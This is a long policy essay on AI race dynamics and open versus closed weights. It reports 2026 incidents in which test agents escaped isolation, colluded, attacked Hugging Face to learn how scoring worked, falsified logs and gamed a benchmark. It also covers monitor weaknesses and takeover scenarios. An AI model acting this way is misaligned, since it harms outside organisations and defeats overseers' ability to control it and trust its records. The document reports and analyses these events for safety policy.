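Suppose 100 customers would each pay $10 for safe AGI, and 40 of them would pay $25 for an unrestricted version. The socially minded laboratory can earn at most $1,000. The company can sell the safe version to 60 people and the unrestricted one to 40, and earn $1,600. It can therefore spend more on developing AGI, and will probably get there first.

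If the laboratory develops AGI first, it might keep the company out of the market. Competition from a safe product lowers what the company can charge for its unrestricted one, perhaps so much that developing it isn't worthwhile. But if the company would enter anyway, the laboratory's presence makes things worse by the laboratory's own standard, because lower prices lead more people to use unrestricted AGI. In that case, the laboratory does best by not trying very hard to win.

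Gans concluded that lasting safety would probably need a global effort run by governments. In the abstract of his working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, he wrote that a socially minded organisation has "neither the incentive nor ability" to limit unrestricted AGI once it has to compete. He was a little less categorical in the published version, *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (Gans, 2025), which gives "a prohibitive financial cost" as the obstacle. A funder rich enough to bear large losses, such as a government, might therefore still be able to limit it.

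The model fits misuse better than loss of control. It measures harm by how much unrestricted AGI people use, so it leaves out the possibility that a careful laboratory could use a few months' lead to solve the control problem. It also takes the demand for unrestricted AGI as given, although a law requiring companies to pay for the damage could make selling it unprofitable. But people can already remove the safeguards from an open-weight model at little cost. Those who share the result don't need to recover the cost of training, so a laboratory would find it even harder to compete with them than with Gans's company.

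### Whether founding OpenAI made the race worse

Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) goes further than Gans, arguing that OpenAI did harm simply by existing. Google's DeepMind had been the clear leader in AI research, and Hoffman thought that a laboratory with such a lead could take the time to check its work if it was about to do something dangerous. OpenAI then became a credible competitor, which gave both laboratories a reason to hurry. Publishing its results also helped create more competitors who might care less about safety.

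Hoffman did not doubt that the founders meant well. He thought it more likely that neither laboratory was working on anything that would lead to superintelligence. In that case OpenAI's papers were a public good, but OpenAI was still drawing money and attention away from research on the control problem. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy had just made its largest grant ever, to OpenAI, in exchange for a board seat for its director.

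Later events support the argument about competitors. Dario Amodei, whom Hoffman mentions as a safety researcher at OpenAI, now runs Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Two of OpenAI's main American rivals thus have leaders who came from OpenAI. The emails that OpenAI published also show that the founders started it partly to compete with Google, so the closer race was partly intentional.

It is less clear that DeepMind would have kept its lead without OpenAI. Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were also doing advanced research in 2017, and any of them might have caught up. Hoffman also discusses only the control problem. The founders were worried about the political problem too, and wanted to prevent a single company from having a comfortable lead. Someone who trusted Google to use its lead carefully and share the results should probably agree with Hoffman, but someone who did not could think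 OpenAI was worth founding even if it made the race more dangerous.

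## Safety incidents and pauses at closed developers in 2026

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can monitor the model, correct it and switch it off, but it still has to train and test it. In 2026 several closed developers admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during training or testing. In the most serious case, nobody had asked for the attack, and a model that had never been available to the public carried out most of it.

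### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which could take many actions in a row without human approval, and tried to cut them off from the internet. It also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents still reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They copied four private code repositories. They had administrator-level access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after first taking over part of one machine. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

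The agents were trying to pass OpenAI's test. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI had not meant the agents to communicate with each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Within hours of making contact, the agents had a way to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. But they assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring program would also check how they got it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never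 set up such a check, so the agents could have passed the test without attacking anyone.

This is a small example of the control problem. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability, but the agents pursued a high score. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined it. OpenAI's training had probably encouraged this. The company reviewed the research model's training and found that some cheating had earned rewards and that cheating had become more common as training went on.

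### Warnings before the attack

The table follows OpenAI's own account of the events.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet during training, against OpenAI's intentions | A team noticed some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Took control of a shared internal service and set off a security alert | On-call staff advised that the tests need not stop |
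| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found, and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice the attack |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests and connected its agents with the attack |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Four days after the announcement, OpenAI discovered that it might be the attacker.

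OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand in early July how significant the agents' messages were. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. I would give the most weight to the restart on 7 July, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its systems, and it had fixed the flaws they used without finding out why hundreds of agents were looking for flaws.

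OpenAI's customers were probably in less danger than Hugging Face. In experiments after the attack, the models were over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged many of the dangerous ones. So OpenAI had stronger safeguards on the models it sold than on the ones it was testing. Keeping a model private does not help much if the developer runs it with fewer safeguards than the public version has.

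### What outside investigators could see

METR and Redwood could investigate because OpenAI gave them access. Three researchers spent six days at its offices and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and private reasoning. These records were much more useful for the investigation than the weights would have been. Someone with the weights could have run the research model again, but could not have read the original messages or learned how OpenAI's staff responded to an alert.

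OpenAI still chose the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from what they published. The investigation did not cover the incidents during training in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI is therefore the only source for much of the account of the missed warnings. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigation's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about the text.

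Even this limited investigation produced a different account from OpenAI's. OpenAI said the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR found that they were mostly trying to understand the scoring. OpenAI also wrote that none of the attempts it saw to falsify records had affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. The two statements may concern different records, but someone who read only OpenAI's would probably have concluded that all the attempts failed.

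According to The Decoder, METR has since argued for independent investigations that go further. Investigators would look for the training that led to the misbehaviour and judge whether the developer's remedies address it. This could take weeks or months. A company could allow such an investigation without publishing anything that would let a competitor run its model, though it might have to show outsiders valuable information about how it trains models.

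### Breaches at other developers

Reports from other developers over the next two months make it hard to accept OpenAI's description of the attack as an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of events.

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that Claude had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic found this by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In August Meta said that its Muse model had broken into another company after a configuration mistake during a test gave it internet access. In September Google reported that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May.

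Three organisations in 141,000 runs is one for every 47,000, and a large developer may run that many tests in a short time. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of these incidents may have been trivial.

Outsiders learned of these incidents in different ways. Hugging Face detected the attack on itself. Anthropic went back through old tests, perhaps because of what had happened at OpenAI. Google disclosed its incidents about four months after they happened, and only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. The number of incidents the public hears about therefore depends on whether developers search their records and report what they find.

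Closed models do have an advantage here. Their developers usually have records of what the models did, so a law could require them to search those records and notify the victims. In 2026 the developers mostly decided for themselves when to do this.

### What the developers stopped

Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it could withdraw the research model without asking thousands of outsiders to delete their copies. By 23 July it had shut down all work that used the model's family and locked away the weights. Two days later it stopped training the model and all others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down a version it had overlooked, which suggests that even one company can lose track of its copies.

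OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, and said on 18 August that its largest planned runs were still on hold (Fortune, 2026). It also introduced stricter monitoring, and wrote that it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to stop the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The monitoring uses a meaningful amount of computing power even when nothing goes wrong.

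These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an internal research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment, and the shutdown mechanism failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the second pause to agents that had probed government websites.

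During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded, and found both previously unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It told the public three weeks later. Around the same time, METR and Redwood described weaknesses they had found in a separate review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

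OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. It had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports.

Anthropic slowed down too, halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer, according to Fortune (2026). In November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data.

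| Developer | What it stopped or delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training | Two weeks, and longer for the largest runs |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Seven weeks until its successor |
| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
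| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Reinforcement learning, in the second row, is training that rewards a model for good results.

### Whether competition left room to pause

Bostrom predicted that a leader with a close rival would be unable to stop for safety work without losing its lead. Much of what the developers said in 2026 supports him. In its February 2026 safety policy, Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) describes the objection that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that it could in theory stop itself. In models of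 racing developers, each company may prefer that everyone slow down but still lose by slowing down alone, which partly answers the objection.

Amodei developed this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarises its plan in three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments would work with the industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but the other two depend on governments and rivals. In the second essay, Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

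But OpenAI and Anthropic did pause, which is unexpected on a strict reading of Bostrom. They may have done so because the pauses were short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead, and a two-week delay about a sixth. The six months of control work in Bostrom's example would use up the whole lead and leave the company three months behind. The events of 2026 therefore fit a weaker version of his prediction, in which close competition limits how long a developer can stop.

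OpenAI's pauses are a fairly easy test even of this version. After the attack on Hugging Face, carrying on as before would have been risky, because a second attack could have brought lawsuits or new laws. OpenAI also needed to repair the systems in which it trained its models. Anthropic was dealing with its own breaches that summer, so OpenAI was not the only developer slowing down.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a better test, since Amodei says no incident prompted it. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits what people intend) and to make its weights harder to steal. Smaller-scale research has continued during the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), this makes up for some of the lost time, but far from all of it. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security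 and compliance, and is moving over 100 more employees.

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The post still concludes that the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The post also notes that Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay had not yet stopped it from releasing products.

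Amodei wrote in the same October post that Anthropic had earlier made a longer delay, holding back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If so, Anthropic was willing to make a substantial sacrifice. But it delayed a general release, and a developer can keep using an unreleased model in its own research. Bostrom was concerned with stopping development itself, which is a larger sacrifice.

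Under another of its new rules, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. If he thinks the longer wait is right for safety, Anthropic is prepared to do only about a fifth of it alone, which gives a rough idea of how much competition still matters. There could be other reasons for the difference, since he calls the 14-day rule an experiment.

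Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". His criticism is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's first model, in which a leader slows down only if it expects its rival to do the same after catching up. Rivals can't rely much on a pause that a company announces afterwards and can end whenever it likes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi makes the harsher objection that Anthropic pushes others to race, much as Hoffman argued about OpenAI. On this view, a six-week delay is small compared with the years by which Anthropic may have helped to speed up the race, though nobody knows how large that effect is.

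### What private weights made possible

None of the closed developers prevented harm by keeping weights private. Only a few OpenAI staff used the research model that attacked Hugging Face, so it was about as closed as a model can be. According to Exame, Anthropic told Axios that keeping its own unreleased models inside the company does not eliminate the risks.

Because the weights were private, the developers could reverse their decisions. OpenAI shut down the research model, cancelled a release and stopped training while it made repairs. In another case, it paused its staff's access to a model designed for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* explains that the company built new tests from these failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access.

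Until release, a developer of open-weight models can find a problem in testing, delay, and retrain the model, just as a closed developer can. It can also have the same kind of accident, since the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test and open-weight developers have to test their models too. Their options differ only after release, which matters most for faults that first appear then, and the cases from 2026 suggest there will be some. OpenAI had months of warnings about its research model and still learned how it behaved from an attack on another company.

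Openness about the intrusion helped the response to it. Hugging Face investigated with an open-weight model and announced the intrusion before anyone knew who was responsible, and its findings later helped OpenAI confirm the connection. OpenAI then published enough detail for other developers to look for similar behaviour in their own tests. A laboratory could disclose or hide such incidents whether or not it published its weights.

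### From these models to AGI

These incidents are more relevant to AGI than most evidence about misuse because the systems did serious harm while pursuing something nobody had asked for. They also show that an ordinary mistake in training or testing can cause the problem without a hostile user or a very ambitious goal, since the agents in July were pursuing a test score.

They were also easy to understand once someone looked. OpenAI found that the models wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the scoring program, and it saw little evidence that they had tried to mislead human reviewers. A more capable system might be harder to understand, either because it had learned that people check its reasoning or because it did not need to write its plans down. According to Exame, anonymous employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that some unreleased models had become harder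 to control as they became more capable. Outsiders cannot test this claim, but it gives no reason to expect the problem to go away as models improve.

The agents first gained access to the internet on 8 July, and OpenAI stopped them 12 days later, on 20 July. Hugging Face could recover from what they did, but an AGI might do much more in 12 days. For example, it might copy its weights to computers that its developer does not control, and the developer would then lose the main advantage of a closed model.

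The hundredfold improvement from OpenAI's ordinary safeguards is encouraging, but may not be enough for a system that does a large share of the world's work. If one agent run in 1,000 led to an attack without safeguards and one in 100,000 with them, a company with ten million runs a day would still have 100 attacks a day. It would need to stop nearly all of them before they did damage, or make the behaviour far rarer.

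The pauses are also only a partial guide to how developers would handle AGI. OpenAI could resume after 11 days because it was mostly repairing software and improving its monitoring, which engineers know how to do. Nobody knows how long it would take to make an AGI controllable, or how a developer would know when that work was finished. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. An extension of several months, while its rivals kept training, would be much stronger evidence against Bostrom's prediction than anything the developers did in 2026.

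## Proposals for sharing benefits without releasing everything

A developer that keeps its weights private can withdraw a dangerous model, but it also decides who may use the model and how much outsiders learn about it. Several proposals would give the public some of the benefits of openness while keeping the most dangerous parts closed. They serve different parts of OpenAI's mission, and each requires the public to trust someone.

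| Arrangement | What it mainly offers the public | What stays closed | Whom the public must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety methods and goals | Protection from danger | Capability research and weights | Developers, to follow their published plans |
| Test capable models before release | Protection from danger | Models that fail | The testers, and whoever sets the pass mark |
| Release weights after a delay | Use of the technology | The newest weights | Developers, to release on time |
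| Give vetted users more access | Protection, through better defences | Weights, and some abilities for most people | Whoever chooses the users |
| Put evaluators inside laboratories | Protection from danger | Almost everything, except to the evaluators | The evaluators, and developers who let them in |
| Share the proceeds | Money | Possibly everything | Companies, courts and charity boards |

### What developers could publish

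Bostrom concluded his 2017 paper by judging each kind of openness separately. Openness about safety techniques seemed to him "unambiguously good", as long as it did not reveal too much else. He also generally welcomed openness about values, goals and governance, because it helps projects whose goals many people share and may build trust between rivals. He was undecided about openness about capabilities, since knowing what AI can do and what developers expect soon helps people prepare but might also intensify a race. Openness about science and source code worried him most, though mainly in the last stages of a race.

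A laboratory that followed this advice would publish how it controls its systems, what it is trying to build and who makes the decisions, but would keep its late capability research private. However, some safety methods also improve capability. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it easier to control and more useful to customers. A company could therefore use Bostrom's proviso to justify a lot of secrecy.

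Openness about capabilities also affects who ends up in control. Bostrom points out that it would help a government see when to take over a leading AI project, whereas publishing science and code would leave less for a government to seize. People who trust their government more than the companies therefore have more reason to want capabilities to be public than people who fear their government.

Some evidence suggests that publishing safety methods and goals is useful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, major developers have begun to adopt published techniques for making open-weight models harder to misuse, and OpenAI used some of them in gpt-oss. Publishing goals has a more limited effect. OpenAI had to file the text of its mission, so Ebrahim could notice that the company had dropped safety from it, but he could not make the company put it back.

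### Testing models before release

In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei proposed mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt weaker models, such as those from startups and universities. He also wrote that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thought this might be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons.

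The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says developers should not release model weights without assessing the risks, including what someone could do with the model after fine-tuning it. If a model is too weak to be dangerous, the report says the benefits of releasing it may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the people deciding will tolerate. It does not settle who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model and does harm with it.

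The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, turns this into a procedure. Testers with full access to the weights try to make the model as dangerous as they can, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The developer then puts the model in one of three zones:

- Green: the risk would be broadly acceptable even if someone removed the safeguards, so the developer can release the weights.
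- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, such as a staged release or access for vetted researchers.
- Red: the model crosses a line for unacceptable harm, so the developer suspends the release.

The framework counts an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because nobody can monitor a downloaded model. It also takes account of society's defences, such as whether companies that make synthetic DNA check their orders, so a model might be acceptable in a well-prepared society but too dangerous in a less prepared one. But people everywhere can download the same weights, so the limit should probably be based on what is safe in the least prepared country.

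The framework cites Z.ai's own two-week staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example, and this example shows a weakness in the yellow zone. If a staged release soon ends with public weights, the public faces the same long-term risk as from an immediate release. People can suppress GLM-5.3's refusals completely, so it is hard to see how the full release could have been green. A developer that grades its own model has an obvious incentive to choose a zone that allows release.

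In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that a model become more open only as its developer demonstrates that this is safe. The developer could do this with a safety case, a document that supports precise claims about a system with evidence and argument. To show why developers need a common standard, they give an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people to make weapons of mass destruction. Around the same time, anyone could download a version of DeepSeek R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks, though those benchmarks did not measure that risk.

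If, as Krueger said, existing tests cannot show that a system is safe, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Some dangerous models will get through if developers may release anything that passes, but developers who must prove safety may never be able to release their most capable models. Özcan and colleagues recognise that requiring proof could leave most of the world without access to those models, but think it might still be the safest course.

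### How small risks add up

Judging a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what already exists, is sensible for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if people can already download something just as dangerous. But each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone will use AI to cause a catastrophe. A regulator allows any release that raises the current risk by less than a quarter, and every new model raises it by a fifth, so all of them are allowed. The risk is 6.2% a year after ten releases and 38% after twenty, even though each model is only a little more dangerous than the one before.

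A limit on total risk would prevent this. If the limit were 3%, the regulator would allow six releases and stop the seventh. The seventh developer could fairly complain that its model would add no more risk, proportionally, than the first did, but the alternative is no limit at all. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends a weaker measure, which is to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

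Marginal risk also depends on which models are used for comparison. The framework recommends only light measures for models much less capable than the best closed ones. But such a model could be the best one criminals can use freely, so its marginal risk could be large.

### Current rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act allows open release but attaches conditions to it. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, which roughly means they are capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, developers of models that pose this risk must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them against hackers.

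A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues note that because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release. Anyone who changes a model enough to significantly alter its risk takes on a developer's duties. This rule may work for a company that adapts a model for hospitals, but a criminal who removes the safeguards will presumably ignore it.

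American rules are weaker. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary scheme. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough at hacking to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order says that the section on this scheme does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for publishing a model, so it does not require anyone to ask the government before releasing weights.

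It is less clear whether the scheme covers open-weight models. On 5 August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that it would not. Eight days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful ones. Outsiders could not check because the government kept the details confidential. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explained that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part.

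Congress is considering a stricter approach. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill introduced on 10 November that would require developers of the most powerful models to give the NSA access before release. The NSA would have 30 days to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

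The deadline could matter, because the American government has devoted few people and little money to testing AI. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The public has no source of information about AI models comparable to the crash test results that the government publishes for cars.

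### Releasing weights after a delay

A developer could also delay releasing a model's weights until it has a more advanced model and defenders have had time to prepare. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes trading this kind of release for an antitrust exemption, which American laboratories want so that they can cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation. The laboratories would have to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation.

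The exemption gives laboratories a reason to keep releasing weights as promised, since a laboratory that stopped could presumably lose it. OpenAI faced no such penalty when it became less open. But if each release depends on an evaluation, a laboratory can blame the evaluators for a delay it wanted anyway.

Choosing the right delay is hard. If OpenAI had published GPT-5's weights in August 2026, a year after launching the model, Kimi K2.6, which scores slightly higher on Epoch's index, would already have been free to download for four months. The release would probably have added little risk, but few businesses would have had a reason to switch. Researchers might still have learned a lot from it. A three-month delay would have given businesses a better model than they could already download, but attackers would have had it too. The Manhattan Institute accepts that only a narrow range of models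 would be both good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

Delaying release also works better for software than for biology. Mozilla used a head start of a few months to repair hundreds of flaws, but even a year might not be long enough to make and distribute a vaccine.

### Access for vetted users

Tiered access lets a developer help defenders without giving everyone the same capabilities. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. The thousands of vulnerabilities that defenders found with Mythos Preview are probably the best evidence for any of these proposals.

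Large technology companies benefit most easily, because they already have engineers who can use such a model. The June executive order is meant to widen the group. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse to find flaws and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse could protect a hospital that never uses the model, as long as the hospital's software suppliers write the patches and the hospital installs them.

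Özcan and colleagues propose a similar system for weights. Only credentialed researchers could download a risky model, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. But if 200 laboratories each had a 1% chance per year of leaking the weights, there would be an 87% chance of at least one leak within a year, and a single leak is enough to defeat the restriction. They also suggest letting researchers work with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them the weights, which seems safer.

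Credentials also don't guarantee that a user is safe. CBS News reports that Anthropic said it had stopped several potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic could do this only because it hosted and monitored the model, so vetted users may need monitoring too.

Tiered access gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the users. Under the executive order, developers and the government would jointly choose trusted partners. That might reassure an American bank, but a hospital in Kenya has little influence over either. The order that cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 in June shows how quickly a government can exclude people for reasons of its own.

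### Evaluators inside laboratories

Tests before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of it. Amodei proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees. Such evaluators might have had a better chance of preventing the attack, because they could watch training and internal use as well as finished products.

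METR's 2026 investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic give some idea of what this could achieve, since they corrected or added to the companies' own accounts. But the investigations were limited in scope, and the companies could remove evidence before publication, so readers had to trust METR's judgement.

The White House accord that several companies signed in September creates a weaker form of outside scrutiny. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company agrees to have an independent auditor or evaluator check whether its controls work, and to have a board committee make sure it fixes any problems. But the accord is voluntary and does not establish a common testing method or a government-appointed auditor, so a company could hire a more lenient auditor than its competitors do and still say it had complied.

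Permanent evaluators would learn more than visitors, but they might come to depend on the company or sympathise with its staff. Even as a visitor, METR let its concern about future invitations affect some of its wording. An evaluator chosen and paid by a regulator would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### Sharing the proceeds

People can benefit from AGI without having access to it if they receive some of the money it makes. Under a windfall clause, a company promises in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Suppose a developer promises half of its yearly profits above $500 billion, then makes a $2 trillion profit in one year. It would give away $750 billion, or about $90 for every person in the world.

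A windfall clause commits a company to share its profits if they become extremely large. Signing it costs the company almost nothing, because profits that large are unlikely, and it doesn't require the company to publish anything. Making the company pay would be difficult, since by then it might be rich enough to influence the courts or the government. Nobody has tested this with profits on such a scale, but OpenAI made a similar promise when it capped profits, and it removed the cap before it took effect.

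The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake has some advantages over a promise to share extreme profits, because the Foundation already owns the shares and they are already worth a lot of money. If OpenAI made $2 trillion in a year and paid it all to shareholders, the Foundation would receive $520 billion, or about $60 for each person in the world. But the Foundation's board would decide how to spend the money. It could fund medical research instead of paying people who had lost their jobs, and those people could not vote the board out.

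Sharing money between developers might also make a race safer. Bostrom suggests that rivals could hold stock in each other so that each still gains if the other succeeds. Suppose, in the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, that two developers care only about money, the leader's lead is 0.2, and the loser gets nothing. The leader then chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. That chance falls to 70% if the developers exchange shares so that the loser gets a quarter of the prize, and to 40% if the loser gets 40% of it. If they split the prize equally, neither has any reason to cut safety to win.

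Real developers also want influence and prestige, which they can't exchange like shares, so the effect would probably be smaller. Large share exchanges might also break antitrust law or reduce price competition. They would help the public mainly by making AGI safer, because the money would still go to the developers' shareholders.

### Whether to wait for the first serious harm

Most of these arrangements assume that somebody should restrict dangerous models before they cause a disaster. Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, thinks it would be better to wait before restricting open weights. He expects open weights to prove unsustainable eventually, but does not want safety advocates to use up their political influence on banning them now.

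Alexander's argument is mostly about politics. He argues that people resist even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster but accept large ones after it begins, so advocates should demand early action only against dangers that would give no useful warning. He thinks a superintelligence that wanted to take over would hide its intentions until it could win, so people must prepare in advance. Criminals who use open-weight models, however, would cause visible damage first, and he thinks governments would respond long before the internet collapsed.

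He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Most past attacks killed nobody, and AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He expects the government would panic and ban everything if an attacker using AI killed even two people.

Alexander's strongest counterargument to his own view is that bioterrorism is rare and AI is improving quickly, so there might be no attack to serve as a warning between AI doubling an attacker's effectiveness and multiplying it by a thousand. If there is one attempt every two years on average and AI makes this jump within a year, there is a 61% chance of no warning. But Alexander expects AI to encourage more attempts, and with five a year, the chance of no warning would be less than 1%. He also thinks that hacking will probably alarm people before bioterrorism does.

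Waiting is also riskier than he suggests because a ban would come too late for weights people had already downloaded, and investigators might never trace the first attack to a model.

Still, events since the attack on Hugging Face fit his view of politics fairly well. Within a few months, companies had paused training, members of Congress had proposed mandatory tests, and the White House had obtained a voluntary agreement. This was faster than the response to years of warnings, though none of it was yet binding law.

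The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, opposes restricting open models on different grounds. It argues that the greater risk at present is the harm restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. Open models give people cheaper and more adaptable tools, and they make it harder for a government to control access to information by pressuring a few companies. Strict rules could also stop American developers from competing with foreign ones. Cato does acknowledge reasonable concerns about cybersecurity and about using Chinese models in some infrastructure.

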